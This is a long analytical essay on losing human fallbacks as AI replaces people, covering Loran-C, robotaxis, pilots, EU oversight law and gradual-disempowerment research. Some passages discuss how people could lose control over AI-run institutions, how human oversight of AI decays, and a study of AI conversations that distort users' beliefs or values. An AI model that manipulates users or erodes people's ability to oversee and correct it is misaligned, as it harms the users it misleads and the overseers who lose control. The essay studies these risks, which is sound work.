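Nobody knows most of these inputs for AI. The 5 is the easiest to estimate, at least for driving and some kinds of diagnosis, where researchers have compared people with machines. The 1,000 depends on how long the machine is out of service and how many other services rely on it. The 300 depends on how well the reserve performs under pressure, which a city can only partly test. It is also unclear whether an inspection would find the fault in time.

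The probability of failure is the hardest input to estimate. If the machine's record is the only evidence, the city would need about 210 periods without a failure to rule out a 1.4% chance of failure per period with 95% confidence. If a period is a year, that is far too long to wait, and companies replace their software much more often. Engineers can study how a system might fail, but their estimates will rest heavily on judgement.

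### Failures that happen all at once

A common-cause failure is a fault that disables many machines at once because they share a design or a supply. Suppose a city has 100,000 robotaxis, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking down on any given day. If the breakdowns are independent, about 100 cars stop each day and passengers hardly notice. If instead a shared software fault stops every car one day in 1,000, the average is still 100 breakdowns a day, but the city has no robotaxis on the day of the fault.

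Crash rates can miss this danger even when they are accurate. Waymo's 271 million miles provide a lot of evidence about ordinary crashes, because each trip is a fairly separate test of the car. They provide much less about a fault that would affect every car, because all the cars running the same software on the same day are close to a single test. Crash figures may not include the resulting harm either. If a robotaxi stops safely but its passenger misses dialysis and dies, the death is not counted as a road death.

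A mild example occurred in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped in the street, and the company suspended its service. Human drivers had trouble too, but most could treat a junction with no working lights as a four-way stop and carry on.

Shared faults also weaken backups. If two systems each fail one time in 1,000 and their failures are independent, they fail together one time in a million. If 5% of the failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together about one time in 20,000, or 50 times as often.

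### How the United States switched off its navigation backup

Radio navigation is an example of a government closing an older system because a better one had replaced it. The fallback was equipment rather than people, and the main argument for closing it was cost, but its supporters have faced similar problems trying to restore it.

Loran was a network of ground transmitters. A receiver worked out its position from small differences in when their signals arrived. The Allies built more than 70,000 receivers in the Second World War, and Loran eventually covered 70% of the northern hemisphere, according to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026). GPS, the American satellite system, was more accurate and worked almost anywhere with a view of the sky, so most users switched.

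In 2009 President Obama declared Loran-C, the version then in use, obsolete. Congress allowed the shutdown if the Coast Guard certified that it would not harm safety at sea and the Department of Homeland Security certified that GPS did not need Loran-C as a backup. Both did so, and the Coast Guard announced in *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010) that it would begin ending transmissions on about 8 February. In a statement on DVIDS, *Coast Guard terminates LORAN-C signal*, it said that only a small percentage of people used the system and that running it was no longer a prudent use of public money. Low use is a weak argument for removing a backup, though, because people mostly need it when the main system fails.

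Congress had considered upgrading Loran-C into a more precise system, eLoran, that could back up GPS. But it did not order a study of whether the country needed a backup until October 2010, eight months after the shutdown began. According to the government's record *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, Congress restricted the dismantling of the old sites in 2014, and in 2018 it told the Secretary of Transportation to provide a land-based backup for GPS timing, if Congress supplied the money.

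Satellite signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, so an attacker can drown them out with a stronger signal (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). King's College London's *Reflections on UK spacepower* describes interference as routine since the war in Ukraine and increasingly common in the Nordic countries. Dana Goward, whose foundation, RNTF, campaigns for backups, writes in his column *GPS Backup at Home* (2026) that airliners regularly receive false signals near conflict zones, though he acknowledges that interference has not yet become a huge problem in the United States.

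As of December 2026, nearly 17 years after the shutdown began, Goward is still urging the Defense Department to build a national ground-based backup. In October a senior official mentioned "ground-based GPS" for military bases, without saying whether civilians could use it. RNTF's *Space Force OneWeb Contract Adds GPS Backup* (2026) reports that the Space Force has also hired the satellite company OneWeb to provide navigation and timing. OneWeb's satellites are separate from GPS, but a severe solar storm could affect both.

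Britain has gone further. According to Mark Brammer's *Prioritizing PNT* (2026), 97% of the country's critical infrastructure depends on satellite navigation. The government's space strategy, excerpted in RNTF's *New UK Space Strategy has lots on Resilient PNT* (2026), estimates that losing the signals would cost £1.4 billion in a day and £7.64 billion in a week. The strategy commits £71 million to an eLoran network. If the network prevented half the loss from a week-long outage, a chance of such an outage above about 1.9% during its lifetime would justify building it. That calculation leaves out running costs and a separate £248 million timing centre.

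The British network also shows how slowly a fallback can return, even with government support. ESA's *Final Presentation of UK Time Distribution (NAVISP EL3-017)* reports that Britain's one working eLoran station can provide accurate time, but that receivers need more stations to work out their position. The government adopted a plan for resilient navigation in 2023. DSIT's *eLoran Programme* (2025) sets targets of starting the service by early 2028 and completing it by 2030, but tells suppliers that these dates aren't a firm commitment. China, Russia, South Korea and Saudi Arabia kept their Loran systems running, so they don't have to rebuild them.

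It is hard to say whether the United States was wrong to close Loran-C. The Obama administration expected to save about $190 million over five years, and the country has not had a long national GPS outage since. The old signal would have been useless to anyone without a Loran receiver. The stronger criticism is that the government gave up the sites and staff before finding out whether an upgraded network was worth having.

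### Is a human reserve the best backup?

Keeping a human reserve causes deaths now in return for protection that the city may never need. In the example, if the chance of failure is 0.5% and there is no inspection, the reserve causes about 10 deaths and prevents 3.5 on average. Closing the reserve is irreversible, but so are the deaths from keeping it open, which the calculation already counts in full. Keeping it open also has option value, but only if the city might learn something that would change its decision.

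Somebody can always say that more will be known next year, so a council that wants to postpone closing a human reserve should name what it expects to learn and when, such as how the machine copes with five winters or a planned shutdown. It should also check that the human practice would help if the machine failed. Preserving the option would have been a poor reason to keep sending boys up chimneys, because adults with brushes could have taken over if a sweeping machine broke.

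A reserve may also perform badly when the city needs it. If its members are so out of practice that 900 people die instead of 300, it saves only 100 lives, and the break-even chance of failure rises from 1.4% to 9.5%. The city could avoid the 5 deaths per period by never letting the reserve work on real cases, but would then have less reason to trust it. The city might also neglect other backups because it believed it already had one. Unannounced drills would give some idea of how good the reserve was, though they would cause some disruption.

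A second machine could be better than either kind of reserve. Britain's strategy calls for several independent navigation systems that are not vulnerable to the same threats. eLoran fits this well because it sends powerful low-frequency signals from the ground. Suppose the city in the example buys a second machine that is as safe as the first in ordinary use. Like the human reserve, it would limit deaths to 300 if the first machine failed, but it has a 20% chance of failing from the same cause. Expected deaths in a failure are then 440, compared with 300 for the human reserve, but the second machine causes no extra deaths while it waits. Leaving money aside, it is the better choice unless the first machine's chance of failing is above about 6.9%.

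Nobody knows the true value of the 20% figure either. Two robotaxi companies may write their own software but use the same chips, phone network and electricity supply. Two medical systems may have learned the same mistake from the same published research. People share some of these weaknesses. A satellite outage would also cut off directions for drivers who rely on their phones, but most could still find their way home. A second supplier also has to stay in business with few customers while the leader keeps improving, so the city might have to subsidise it, as it would a human reserve.

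## What the loss could mean for society as a whole

A city that has lost its human drivers still has human doctors, engineers and council members. Every phase-out described so far left people most other kinds of work and usually kept them in charge. Elevator operators could look for jobs in shops and factories. When airlines stopped hiring flight engineers, two pilots still commanded the plane.

If AI outperformed people at most tasks, a displaced driver might find that AI was also better at the next job they tried. If AI had better judgement too, the argument for replacing the driver would also apply to the officials who regulate driving.

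David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks the costs of employing people, apart from wages, could exceed the value of their work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, he accepted economists' standard argument that machines can't do everything at once, so even if they do everything better, people can still earn something in the work where they are least far behind. But suppose a clerk produces $20 of work an hour, while waiting for her and correcting her mistakes costs $25. A firm would then turn her away even if she worked for free.

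### Why it matters whether institutions need people

Kulveit, Duvenaud and their colleagues hypothesize that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them, without any sudden takeover. They call this gradual disempowerment. People as a whole could end up with little say even if each AI did what its owner asked.

The main premise is that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Voters and customers have some explicit control over governments and companies, but people also have informal leverage because they do the work, pay the taxes and serve in the army. If wage taxes supply 80% of a government's revenue, a general strike that halves work costs it 40% of its income. If they supply only 5%, the same strike costs it 2.5%, and the government can more easily outlast the strikers.

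Kulveit and colleagues apply this to the economy, culture and the state. In the economy, people who earn less also buy less, so companies have less reason to make what those people want. In culture, people have so far written the songs, news and arguments that others choose between, but AI could come to produce most of them. A state that can collect taxes from AI companies and use machines as police and clerks depends less on its citizens' cooperation. Duvenaud gives the example of a coup, which today fails if enough soldiers refuse to take part.

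Losses in one area can worsen losses in others. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising, a government that depends on those companies for revenue has a reason to favour them, and a public that gets its news from AI may see nothing wrong with the arrangement. People who lose their jobs would normally turn to politics for help, but by then their votes may have less influence.

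Countries that live off oil provide a partial test, since their governments need less tax from citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over a longer period and found in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A government that needs less from its citizens doesn't always treat them worse, and strong institutions may help if they exist before the money arrives. But even oil states need people to staff their armies, ministries and hospitals, so they can't show what would happen in a country that needed hardly anyone.

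### Where safety arguments come in

The main pressures in Kulveit and colleagues' account are competition, scale and efficiency, not safety. A company replaces its staff because a rival has done so, and a country automates because it fears falling behind. They come closest to describing a safety argument in their discussion of the state, where human decisions could come to look like a "security risk".

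Duvenaud went further in the interview, saying that people will seem too unreliable to involve in anything important. The law already forbids companies to hire 12-year-olds, even those willing to work for low pay, and he expects adults to end up in a similar position. Letting a human surgeon operate would seem like letting a child operate while visiting a parent at work. He still thinks competition will cause this change, but people would object to human surgeons on the grounds that they endanger patients.

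The rest of the connection is an inference that combines their hypothesis with the safety ratchet. Competition on price usually leaves a niche for people who will pay more, as it has for handmade furniture. A patient who trusts human surgeons could pay extra to have one operate. A negligence rule or an insurance clause could remove that option, because the hospital could no longer offer the operation at any price she could afford.

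Safety arguments could also change what regulators do. When competition pushes companies to do something most people dislike, the usual remedy is a law that binds all of them, such as one requiring a minimum number of human staff. But a regulator who believes that human staff cause avoidable deaths will be reluctant to require them. Regulators are best placed to slow the market's shift away from human staff, but they would then be adding to the pressure for it.

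The safety argument works less well for decisions about what a society should aim for. A robotaxi can have a lower crash rate than a human driver, but no similar figure shows whether a council was right to spend money on parks instead of libraries. To justify replacing the council, somebody would have to treat a question about values as if it had a correct answer, or argue that the council decides too slowly in an emergency. The second argument is easier to make and could lead people to give AI some important powers, such as ordering an evacuation or responding to a missile, but it doesn't justify handing over the budget. The safety argument alone is therefore more likely to lead to people losing operational jobs than votes. Their votes would be at risk mainly if losing those jobs weakened them.

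### Four capacities people could lose

Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing influence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, do not count it as disempowerment when someone who has GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) accepts that people already rely on pilots, judges and engineers whose work they barely understand. It argues that delegation still gives people more power to act if they can shape the goals, get reasons they can use, object and obtain a remedy, and switch to an alternative when dependence becomes dangerous.

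People need to be able to check AI's work, refuse it, run essential services without it, and change course later. A small trained corps could provide only some of this.

Checking is the task best suited to a corps. If a system makes a serious mistake in 1% of its decisions, a random sample of about 300 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one, whether the system decides 10,000 cases or 10 million. If the checkers recognise only 40% of the mistakes they see, they need about 750 cases. But no sample is large enough to reveal a kind of mistake that none of them can recognise, and such mistakes become more likely as AI gets further ahead. To discover them, the checkers would have to rely on other AI systems or wait for the consequences.

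The corps also has to stay good at its job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising a capable system erodes the skill and attention that supervision requires. The checkers would therefore need to handle some cases themselves, as the proposed corps of radiologists would.

Collective refusal of AI depends much more on numbers than individual refusal does. One patient can refuse a machine's diagnosis if a human doctor is available, so a modest supply of doctors can protect individual choice. Collective refusal works only if the people who refuse do work that others need. New York's elevator operators had that power when they went on strike in 1945. A reserve of 50 well-trained operators would have preserved the skill but not the leverage, because 50 people couldn't have brought the city to a halt by striking. Similarly, soldiers who refuse to join a coup have little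 leverage if machines make up most of the army.

The number of people needed to run an essential service without AI depends on the service. Suppose a city has 2,000 dialysis patients who each need three return trips a week. Those 12,000 one-way trips would take 160 drivers making 75 trips each. Getting half a million commuters to work would require people across the population to be able to drive, but commuting can often wait a few days. A city could therefore protect its most urgent transport with relatively few drivers. Coping is harder when several services fail together, because the same volunteers can't drive ambulances, run the water plant and read scans. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has historically been resilient because it has many parts that fail for different reasons. Widespread reliance on a few AI models would weaken that protection.

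Changing course later takes experts who know how to rebuild a human practice, a public that wants the change and a government that has to listen. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone isn't disempowerment as long as people keep real decision rights, other options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who calls a loss permanent has to explain why none of these could work any more. This test is useful because showing that a society depends on AI is much easier than showing that it could never stop.

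Society may benefit from many people learning, even if no particular skill matters. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who make decisions by combining general knowledge, which a community shares, with knowledge of their own situation. Someone who studies a problem helps herself and adds a little to what everyone knows. If AI gives her a good enough answer, she stops studying and the shared stock of knowledge shrinks. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in the model, but very accurate AI can make them worse off, with a tipping point in the stock of shared knowledge. This result assumes that the stock depends on human learning. If AI also adds knowledge that people can use, the case for mass learning is weaker.

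A human reserve of the kind suggested for drivers and radiologists could preserve much of society's ability to check AI and survive an outage, but it would do little for people's bargaining power. A country could have excellent emergency crews and auditors while most of its citizens had no way to pressure the government.

### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks scenarios like this leave out most of politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he credits Kulveit and colleagues with bringing the economy, culture and the state into a debate that was mostly about technology, but objects that their feedback loops only ever reinforce the decline. People in the scenario lose their jobs, income and influence without putting up meaningful opposition, which is not how people have usually behaved. Jedlička expects them to interpret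 what is happening, organise and fight over it, perhaps well before the most capable AI arrives. The trend could then split, stop or reverse.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates governments that chase visible crises and neglect slow ones, which drains the expertise they would need to question their AI systems. In the simulation, human capacity passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 with measures such as formal ways to contest decisions. But Sahoo assumed the parameters rather than estimating them from data, and the model contains only reinforcing loops, which make decline almost inevitable. The dates are therefore not much use as a forecast.

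Adding resistance doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people lose 5% of their remaining influence each year. They might not push back at all, or each year they might win back 5% of what they have lost so far. In the last row of the table, winning influence back takes influence, so people with half their original influence recover it at half that rate.

| How people respond | Influence left after 20 years | Influence left after 60 years |
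|---|---|---|
| They don't push back | 36% | 5% |
| They win back 5% of the loss each year | 56% | 50% |
| They win it back more slowly as their influence falls | 49% | 25% |

Influence settles at half in the second row but keeps falling in the third, even though people never stop resisting. The disagreement between Jedlička and Kulveit therefore depends partly on whether people can resist in a way that doesn't rely on the influence they are losing. Voting might be one such way, since an unemployed person has as many votes as an employed one, but striking is not. Resisting early also helps, because people still have most of their influence then.

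Some critics doubt that people need to work to stay in control. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that the money from automation has to go somewhere. A government could tax it and share it out. Pensioners already live partly on investments and transfers, and few politicians ignore them. Shareholders receive profits from companies whose daily business they don't understand.

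Duvenaud thinks this protection is worth building, but more fragile than it looks. He compares future human owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had political connections but still missed out on most of the new wealth. If people came to own a huge machine economy they neither ran nor understood, others might stop respecting their claim to it. He admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep a small share forever. Even a small share of a much larger economy could make them rich. The comparison is also imperfect, because the aristocracy lost out mainly to other people, who had interests and votes of their own.

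*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sympathetic critique, argues that these scenarios still rely on AI being misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its users don't share. If every citizen had a loyal and very capable AI adviser, it could warn her that a new law would weaken her vote. Duvenaud calls such advice the biggest reason for hope, but sees two problems with it. People can all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as before the First World War. A government also might not allow citizens to have AI that was good at organising protests against it.

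Refusing safer machines would also lead to deaths. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.19 million people a year die on the roads. If driverless cars could halve that everywhere, each year of delay would mean nearly 600,000 avoidable deaths. Restrictions can take away choices too, especially from people who can't drive. Kulveit and colleagues concede that limits on AI would sacrifice some of its value. But how much is lost depends heavily on how much human activity a society keeps. Leaving 1% of driving to people would lead to about 6,000 of those avoidable deaths a year, which is still a lot, but a hundredth of the number from leaving all of it to them.

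### Attempts to measure lost influence

Several researchers tried in 2026 to model or measure the decline. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, start with skill. They write H for human skill, from 0 to 1, and D for the share of tasks that people delegate. Skill then changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

- α is how fast people learn from practice.
- β is how fast they forget what they don't practise.
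- ε is a small allowance (0.01) for learning from scratch.

In a second equation, people delegate more when the machine is better than they are and when others delegate. In simulations, skill stays above 0.80 while the machine's ability is below 0.80. Skill falls to 0.59 when the machine's ability reaches 0.85, and to 0.16 when it reaches 0.90. Once skill is near zero, it recovers very slowly, because people need some skill to learn more. Park and colleagues also find that requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more skill than their baseline.

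The 20% figure should not guide policy yet. If people delegate the other 80%, skill settles near 1 − 4β/α under the equation above. That is 0.8 if people learn 20 times as fast as they forget, but close to zero if they learn only four times as fast. Park and colleagues' estimates from school test scores (0.013 for α and 0.004 for β) imply that people learn only about three times as fast as they forget. Their simulations give more favourable results because machines sometimes fail and can't do every task, which gives people extra practice. The evidence for the forgetting rates is also thin. The medical rate comes from the Polish colonoscopy study, whose result later research did not reproduce. A model of skill, even a perfect one, also leaves out votes, ownership and bargaining power.

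*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, models power by looking at which groups are large enough to settle a decision. Suppose five doctors run a hospital committee by majority vote, so any three of them can decide. If the hospital adds four AI members, a majority is five. Only one of the 126 possible groups of five consists entirely of doctors, while the four AIs need just one doctor to join them. The doctors would also lose power if the hospital cut their seats, or if an AI chose which proposals reached them. In the second case, counting seats would not reveal the loss, because the doctors would still cast every vote.

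In the model's end state, a single smallest group can decide everything. That group could also be a few people, so the end state is a concentration of power but not necessarily rule by AI. The model offers a way to track the change, but not to estimate how likely or how fast it is. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions. They also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making, which would reveal a missing fallback before anyone needed it.

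Sharma and colleagues have the largest set of real data, 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, where some of them work. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things, adopt values that weren't their own or act against their values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but that trend comes from conversations that users chose to give feedback on, and the mix of those users may have changed. Users rated the risky conversations more highly than average, which suggests that customer satisfaction would be a poor way to detect the problem. The study measures what might happen to one person in one chat, so it can't show whether people as a group are losing influence over companies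 or governments.

A simpler indicator, which Benjamin Boudreaux suggests in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), is how often people override an AI's recommendation. He also says his own agency has grown in many ways, because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to build. Using AI more therefore doesn't necessarily reduce human influence.

Override rates are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Suppose a supervisor catches 40% of a machine's mistakes. If the machine's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, her correct overrides fall from 4% of cases to 0.8%, even though she is equally attentive. The rate would drop similarly if she had stopped reading the cases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which concerns AI companies that use AI to do their research, addresses this by tracking both how much oversight the work needs and how much oversight people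 achieve.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes testing supervisors more directly by slipping in mistakes they ought to catch. An attentive supervisor would still catch about 40% of them, while one who approves everything would catch none. A reply to the post warns that this test misses institutional failures, such as when a supervisor notices a mistake but lets it through for fear of liability.

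## What has kept people in place, and at what cost

Many current laws counter the safety ratchet by requiring a person to be in the cockpit or involved in a decision, or by limiting what machines may do. These laws are one reason people still do work that machines could take over. They can also be expensive, and some keep a person in a job without ensuring that anyone can still do it.

### Truck operators in California

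In 2023 California legislators passed Assembly Bill 316, which would have required a trained operator in every self-driving truck. Supporters presented it as protection for both road users and the state's 60,000 truckers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and vetoed a nearly identical bill in September 2024. Lobel approves, and writes that Newsom based the first veto on evidence that self-driving trucks improve safety. But in his veto message, Newsom mainly argued that the bill was unnecessary because the Department of Motor Vehicles could already regulate the trucks. In 2024 he complained that legislators had not accepted his office's amendments.

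Driverless trucks stayed off California's roads after the vetoes because the state still banned self-driving vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, a ban it lifted in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the new conditions. Before a manufacturer can apply to run heavy trucks commercially, it must test them for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one. It must also present a structured argument that its trucks are safe. The rules therefore require safety drivers only for part of the testing.

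A million miles of testing provides little evidence about serious crashes. At US rates for 2021, human-driven trucks would average about 0.4 injury crashes and 0.02 fatal ones over that distance. A truck three times as dangerous would still have about a one-in-three chance of finishing the tests without injuring anyone.

The truckers' union sued the California DMV on 5 August. Teamsters California (2026) accuses the DMV of circumventing state law. *US Drivers' Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation* (Herger, 2026) lists the main complaints: the DMV used a fast procedure meant for minor changes, did no full economic study and wrongly concluded that the rules would not eliminate jobs. The union says the rules threaten more than 200,000 jobs. Testing went ahead, and *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) names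 Aurora and Kodiak among the first companies with permits. Most of the complaints are about procedure, so the union could win without showing that the trucks are unsafe.

Keeping a human operator in the cab of a driverless truck would be an expensive way to prevent crashes. US trucking companies spend nearly $1 a mile on drivers' pay and benefits, or about $100 million per 100 million miles. Human-driven trucks have about 1.7 fatal crashes and 36 injury crashes over that distance. If driverless trucks crashed as often and an operator prevented half of those crashes, the $100 million would prevent about 0.9 fatal and 18 injury crashes. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so safety alone would not justify the cost unless driverless trucks were much more dangerous than human-driven ones. Protecting jobs is a separate reason to keep an operator,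 and supporters of the bills were open about it.

### A cap on robotaxis in Washington

Washington, DC, considered limiting the number of robotaxis instead. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a revised bill that would have allowed 200 robotaxis per company and 800 citywide. Raising the cap would have required new legislation. The bill would also have given ride-hailing drivers a right to bargain collectively. It failed on 12 November, two days after its sponsor released the revision, according to FOX 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (2026). Because the bill would have opened the city to paid robotaxi services, its defeat protects human drivers more than the cap would have.

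A cap on robotaxis keeps many people driving in ordinary traffic by preventing safer trips. Suppose passengers wanted 1,800 robotaxis, the city allowed 800, and each of the other 1,000 would have driven 50,000 miles a year. At the Phoenix crash rates, having people drive those 50 million miles instead would lead to about 70 more injury crashes a year. The city would keep far more practiced drivers than it needs for urgent trips.

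The bill would also have charged companies 7.5 cents a mile. If all 800 cars drove 50,000 miles a year, that would raise $3 million annually. For the first three years, a quarter of what remained after administrative costs would have gone to retraining displaced drivers. At that mileage, this fee would have provided at most $750,000 a year for retraining. The retraining was for jobs in the self-driving industry, so it would not have kept people in practice as drivers.

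### One pilot or two

Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot fly an airliner alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long-haul flights could carry fewer pilots. In 2025 the European Union's air safety agency, EASA, concluded that a level of safety equal to that of two pilots at the controls "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits.

*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) gives reasons for keeping two pilots in the cockpit, based on interviews, a survey, earlier research and two simulator experiments. Pilots normally check each other's decisions. In one simulated emergency, the pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and nobody corrected it until the second pilot came back and they worked through the choice together. A pilot who has just woken can be impaired for up to 35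 minutes, and most of the pilots in one experiment found it hard to stick to a fixed recovery period. In one simulation study, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had fallen ill. The sensors that might replace the second pilot for this task are less accurate. A lone pilot also could not leave the seat for two hours or more, and healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours.

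Some of the evidence was less worrying. Crews who had to cut a rest short did not perform measurably worse in the simulator, although few took part. Rutten and colleagues also couldn't judge how well the manufacturers' planned systems would work, because the manufacturers had not supplied details.

The US task force asked in 1981 whether safety required a third crew member, while EASA asked whether one pilot could be shown to be as safe as two. Fatal crashes are too rare to settle either question, so the side with the burden of proof will usually lose. EASA's approach stops a regulator from dropping a staffing rule just because nobody can measure what the person adds. If one pilot with better automation would be just as safe, airlines will pay years of unnecessary wages. Rutten and colleagues expect the current proposal to save airlines little unless regulators also relax the limits on pilots'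 working hours, so this cost is probably low for now.

EASA wants manufacturers to introduce the new cockpit aids on flights that still have two pilots. That is a good way to learn about the aids before giving up the second pilot as a fallback. Unions have an interest in the outcome, and *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* announces that the International Transport Workers' Federation has joined the campaign against removing the second pilot. But Dutch and German aerospace research centres, not the unions, did the research.

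A regulator can also bring back a second pilot. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citation business jets. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) puts the number of aircraft at roughly 1,250. The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the old conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). Two aviation groups want to see the data behind the decision (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*). The reversal was possible because these jets still have a second pilot's seat and plenty of people can fill it. By the time airlines had retired their older jets, the flight engineer's seat was gone and few people could have filled it.

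### Human review in European law

Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human look at the decision.

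Courts can check whether human reviewers have a real role. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber dismissed drivers for alleged fraud. But Article 22 guarantees only a reviewer, so a bank could comply with a handful of people who can review credit decisions, even if nobody on its staff could run a lending business without the software.

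The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU published an amending law on 24 July 2026 that delayed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* describes. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains that the delay should give time for technical standards to be ready.

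Lobel's criticism of human-in-the-loop rules applies here, because neither law requires evidence that the human improves the result. Article 14 also requires someone who can stop the machine, which is much easier to provide than someone who can do the machine's job afterwards.

### Britain's red flags

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is the standard warning about rules that protect people from machines. It limited self-propelled vehicles to 2 mph in towns and 4 mph in the country, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. According to an article republished by Human Progress, the horse-drawn carriage and railway lobbies backed the Act, with safety as the excuse.

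The article offers no evidence for the lobbying, and the Act was more reasonable in 1865 than it sounds now, because the vehicles were heavy steam engines that frightened horses and damaged roads. Karl Benz did not patent his petrol car until 1886. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878, but somebody still had to walk ahead, and the low speed limits lasted until 1896, when Parliament exempted light vehicles from most of these rules. The clearest harm to the car industry therefore came between 1886 and 1896, when rules written for steam engines still applied to petrol cars. Pedestrians probably benefited from the delay, since fast cars later killed and injured many of them.

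Railways and carriage owners could benefit from the Act whether or not they had lobbied for it. Walking in front of an engine with a flag did not help anyone learn or keep the skill of driving a coach. The Act protected horse transport by slowing down its competitor. Requiring an operator in every self-driving truck could work similarly, by removing most of the savings that make the truck attractive.

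### When the person in the loop preserves nothing

People tend to accept a machine's advice even when they have reason to doubt it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a building during a simulated fire. All 26 people in the main test followed the robot, although it had just guided half of them badly.

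An AI's mistakes can mislead experts too. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the right answer 82% of the time when the suggested rating was correct, but only about 45% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%. Expertise helped, but a hospital that relied on even the very experienced radiologists to catch the AI's mistakes would have missed more than half of them.

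Attention also fades when a machine is usually right. Htin gives the example of Sriwijaya Air flight 182, which crashed off Indonesia in 2021. The automatic throttle malfunctioned, and the pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disconnected, they could not recover.

The operator may then take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while an operator with little real control absorbs the responsibility, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

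Htin's main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was streaming a television show. Investigators found that the software had detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash but never recognised her as one. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and the driver pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. Uber settled with the victim's family and faced no criminal charge. The driver deserved some of the blame, but Uber had relied on one person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours, which people do badly.

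Blaming operators can also strengthen the case for removing them, because a crash that investigators record as human error counts against humans even if the machine failed first. The often repeated claim that human error causes 94% of serious crashes has misled people in much the same way.

A person in the loop stays skilled only by regularly doing the task. Htin recommends adding some friction, for example by having judges enter their own reasoning before they see a computer's risk score. This may reduce accuracy somewhat, since clinicians in the 2025 trial of a collaborative diagnostic system scored slightly lower when they gave their opinion first. But doctors who commit to an answer before seeing the machine's answer get practice with every case, and the hospital gets a record of how skilled they still are. The physician review that Froomkin and colleagues want to require would preserve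 much more skill if it worked this way.

### Three fallbacks that people have kept

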